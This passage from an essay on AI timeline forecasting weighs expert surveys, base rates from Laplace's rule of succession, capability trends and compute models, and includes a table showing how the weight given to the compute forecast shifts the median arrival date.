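Surveys are the usual alternative to a model. They can include the views of people who doubt that current methods will work, which a compute model can't. But the AI Impacts respondents gave answers 56 years apart to two questions that sound almost the same, and the survey's designers don't know why the gap is so large. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so at least one of the two answers must be badly off. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

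The surveys' forecasts have also moved earlier each time. The date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasts that keep moving earlier were probably too late to begin with, and the latest answers are almost two years old.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd's own extrapolations of existing trends. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who had expected their six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months would have done well. But 18 months is a short test, and predicting the next model is easier than predicting human-level AI.

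Base rates ignore the details of AI. Researchers have tried to build human-level AI since about 1956, roughly 70 years, without success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, puts the chance of no success in the next t years at 71 ÷ (71 + t). This gives a 12% chance of success within ten years and a median wait of 71 years. This distribution has the same fat tail as the wait for the missing insight, because each failure is evidence that success is hard.

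The answer depends on the year the count begins. A forecaster who thinks serious attempts began with AlexNet in 2012 counts only 14 failures, which gives a 40% chance within ten years and a median wait of 15 years. The rule also ignores progress and would give the same answer if AI were still at its 1956 level, so it works best as a check on forecasters who are nearly certain of an early date.

### Direct trends in capability

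Measurements of what AI can do bear more directly on timelines than measurements of its inputs, but they also depend on where the forecaster sets the threshold. The length of task that AI can complete varies greatly with the kind of task and the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. A forecaster who asks when AI will complete month-long tasks could therefore conclude that it already has, or that it is still a long way off.

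Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts that predict imminent superintelligence, compares these trends with records of how companies use AI. His main evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* comes from OpenAI and Google, where real work is messier than a benchmark and AI completes much shorter tasks. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This is hard to reconcile with METR's report on Anthropic, but METR measured the pace of progress by scores on well-specified tests, and AI could be improving twice as fast on such tests and much more slowly on ordinary work. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures.

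Forecasts based on capability trends can also depend on compute. The AI Futures model uses effective compute to extrapolate its capability measurements, so if compute and capability forecasts both point to the late 2020s, a forecaster should not count them as two separate pieces of evidence. A capability trend measures AI progress without any comparison with brains, and a compute model is most useful for predicting when that trend will speed up or slow down, for example if spending stops growing.

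### How much weight?

The best argument for giving compute models a lot of weight is that the alternatives have done worse. Surveys and superforecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, and forecasters who rely on intuition get no warning when spending or chip supply changes. Compute models also have explicit assumptions, so critics could find Cotra's error about algorithmic progress, correct it and get a new date, which they couldn't do with a survey median of 2042.

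The argument for giving these models little weight is that they have so often assigned low probabilities to outcomes that later happened or came to look likely. Cotra's model gave less than 10% to dates that now look typical. The AI Futures model was more detailed, but it still gave less than 4% to a speedup that METR reported within three months. The AI Futures Project itself finds it increasingly hard to treat training compute as a single number that determines what AI can do. Alexander recommends treating such forecasts as small updates from near-total to partial uncertainty.

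The weight given to the compute forecast can matter more than anything inside the model. The next table mixes two forecasts from the examples above. One is the compute forecast in which AI might need an insight and the rate of discovery is uncertain. The other is the base rate that starts in 1956.

| Weight on the compute forecast | Chance within 6 years | Chance within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
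| 25% | 23% | 36% | 43 years |
| 50% | 39% | 51% | 19 years |
| 75% | 54% | 65% | 6 years |

Raising the weight from 50% to 75% brings the median forward by 13 years, but raises the chance of arrival within six years by only 15 percentage points. The median shifts this much because much of the probability falls in year 6 and most of the rest is spread over many decades. Two people can therefore give medians more than a decade apart while disagreeing only modestly about the next six years, and giving probabilities for particular years would show how modest that disagreement is.

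The weight should also depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. Over the next two or three years, developers will mostly use chips they have already ordered and methods that resemble today's, so a compute model should get most of the weight for predicting how much training they can do. It should get less for predicting what that training will achieve, because direct measurements of capability are better evidence of that. Beyond about ten years, the growth rates are guesses, and the lack of some insight could have held back progress, so the compute forecast should get no more weight than the forecaster's own probability that existing methods, with ordinary improvements, are enough to reach the predicted capabilities.
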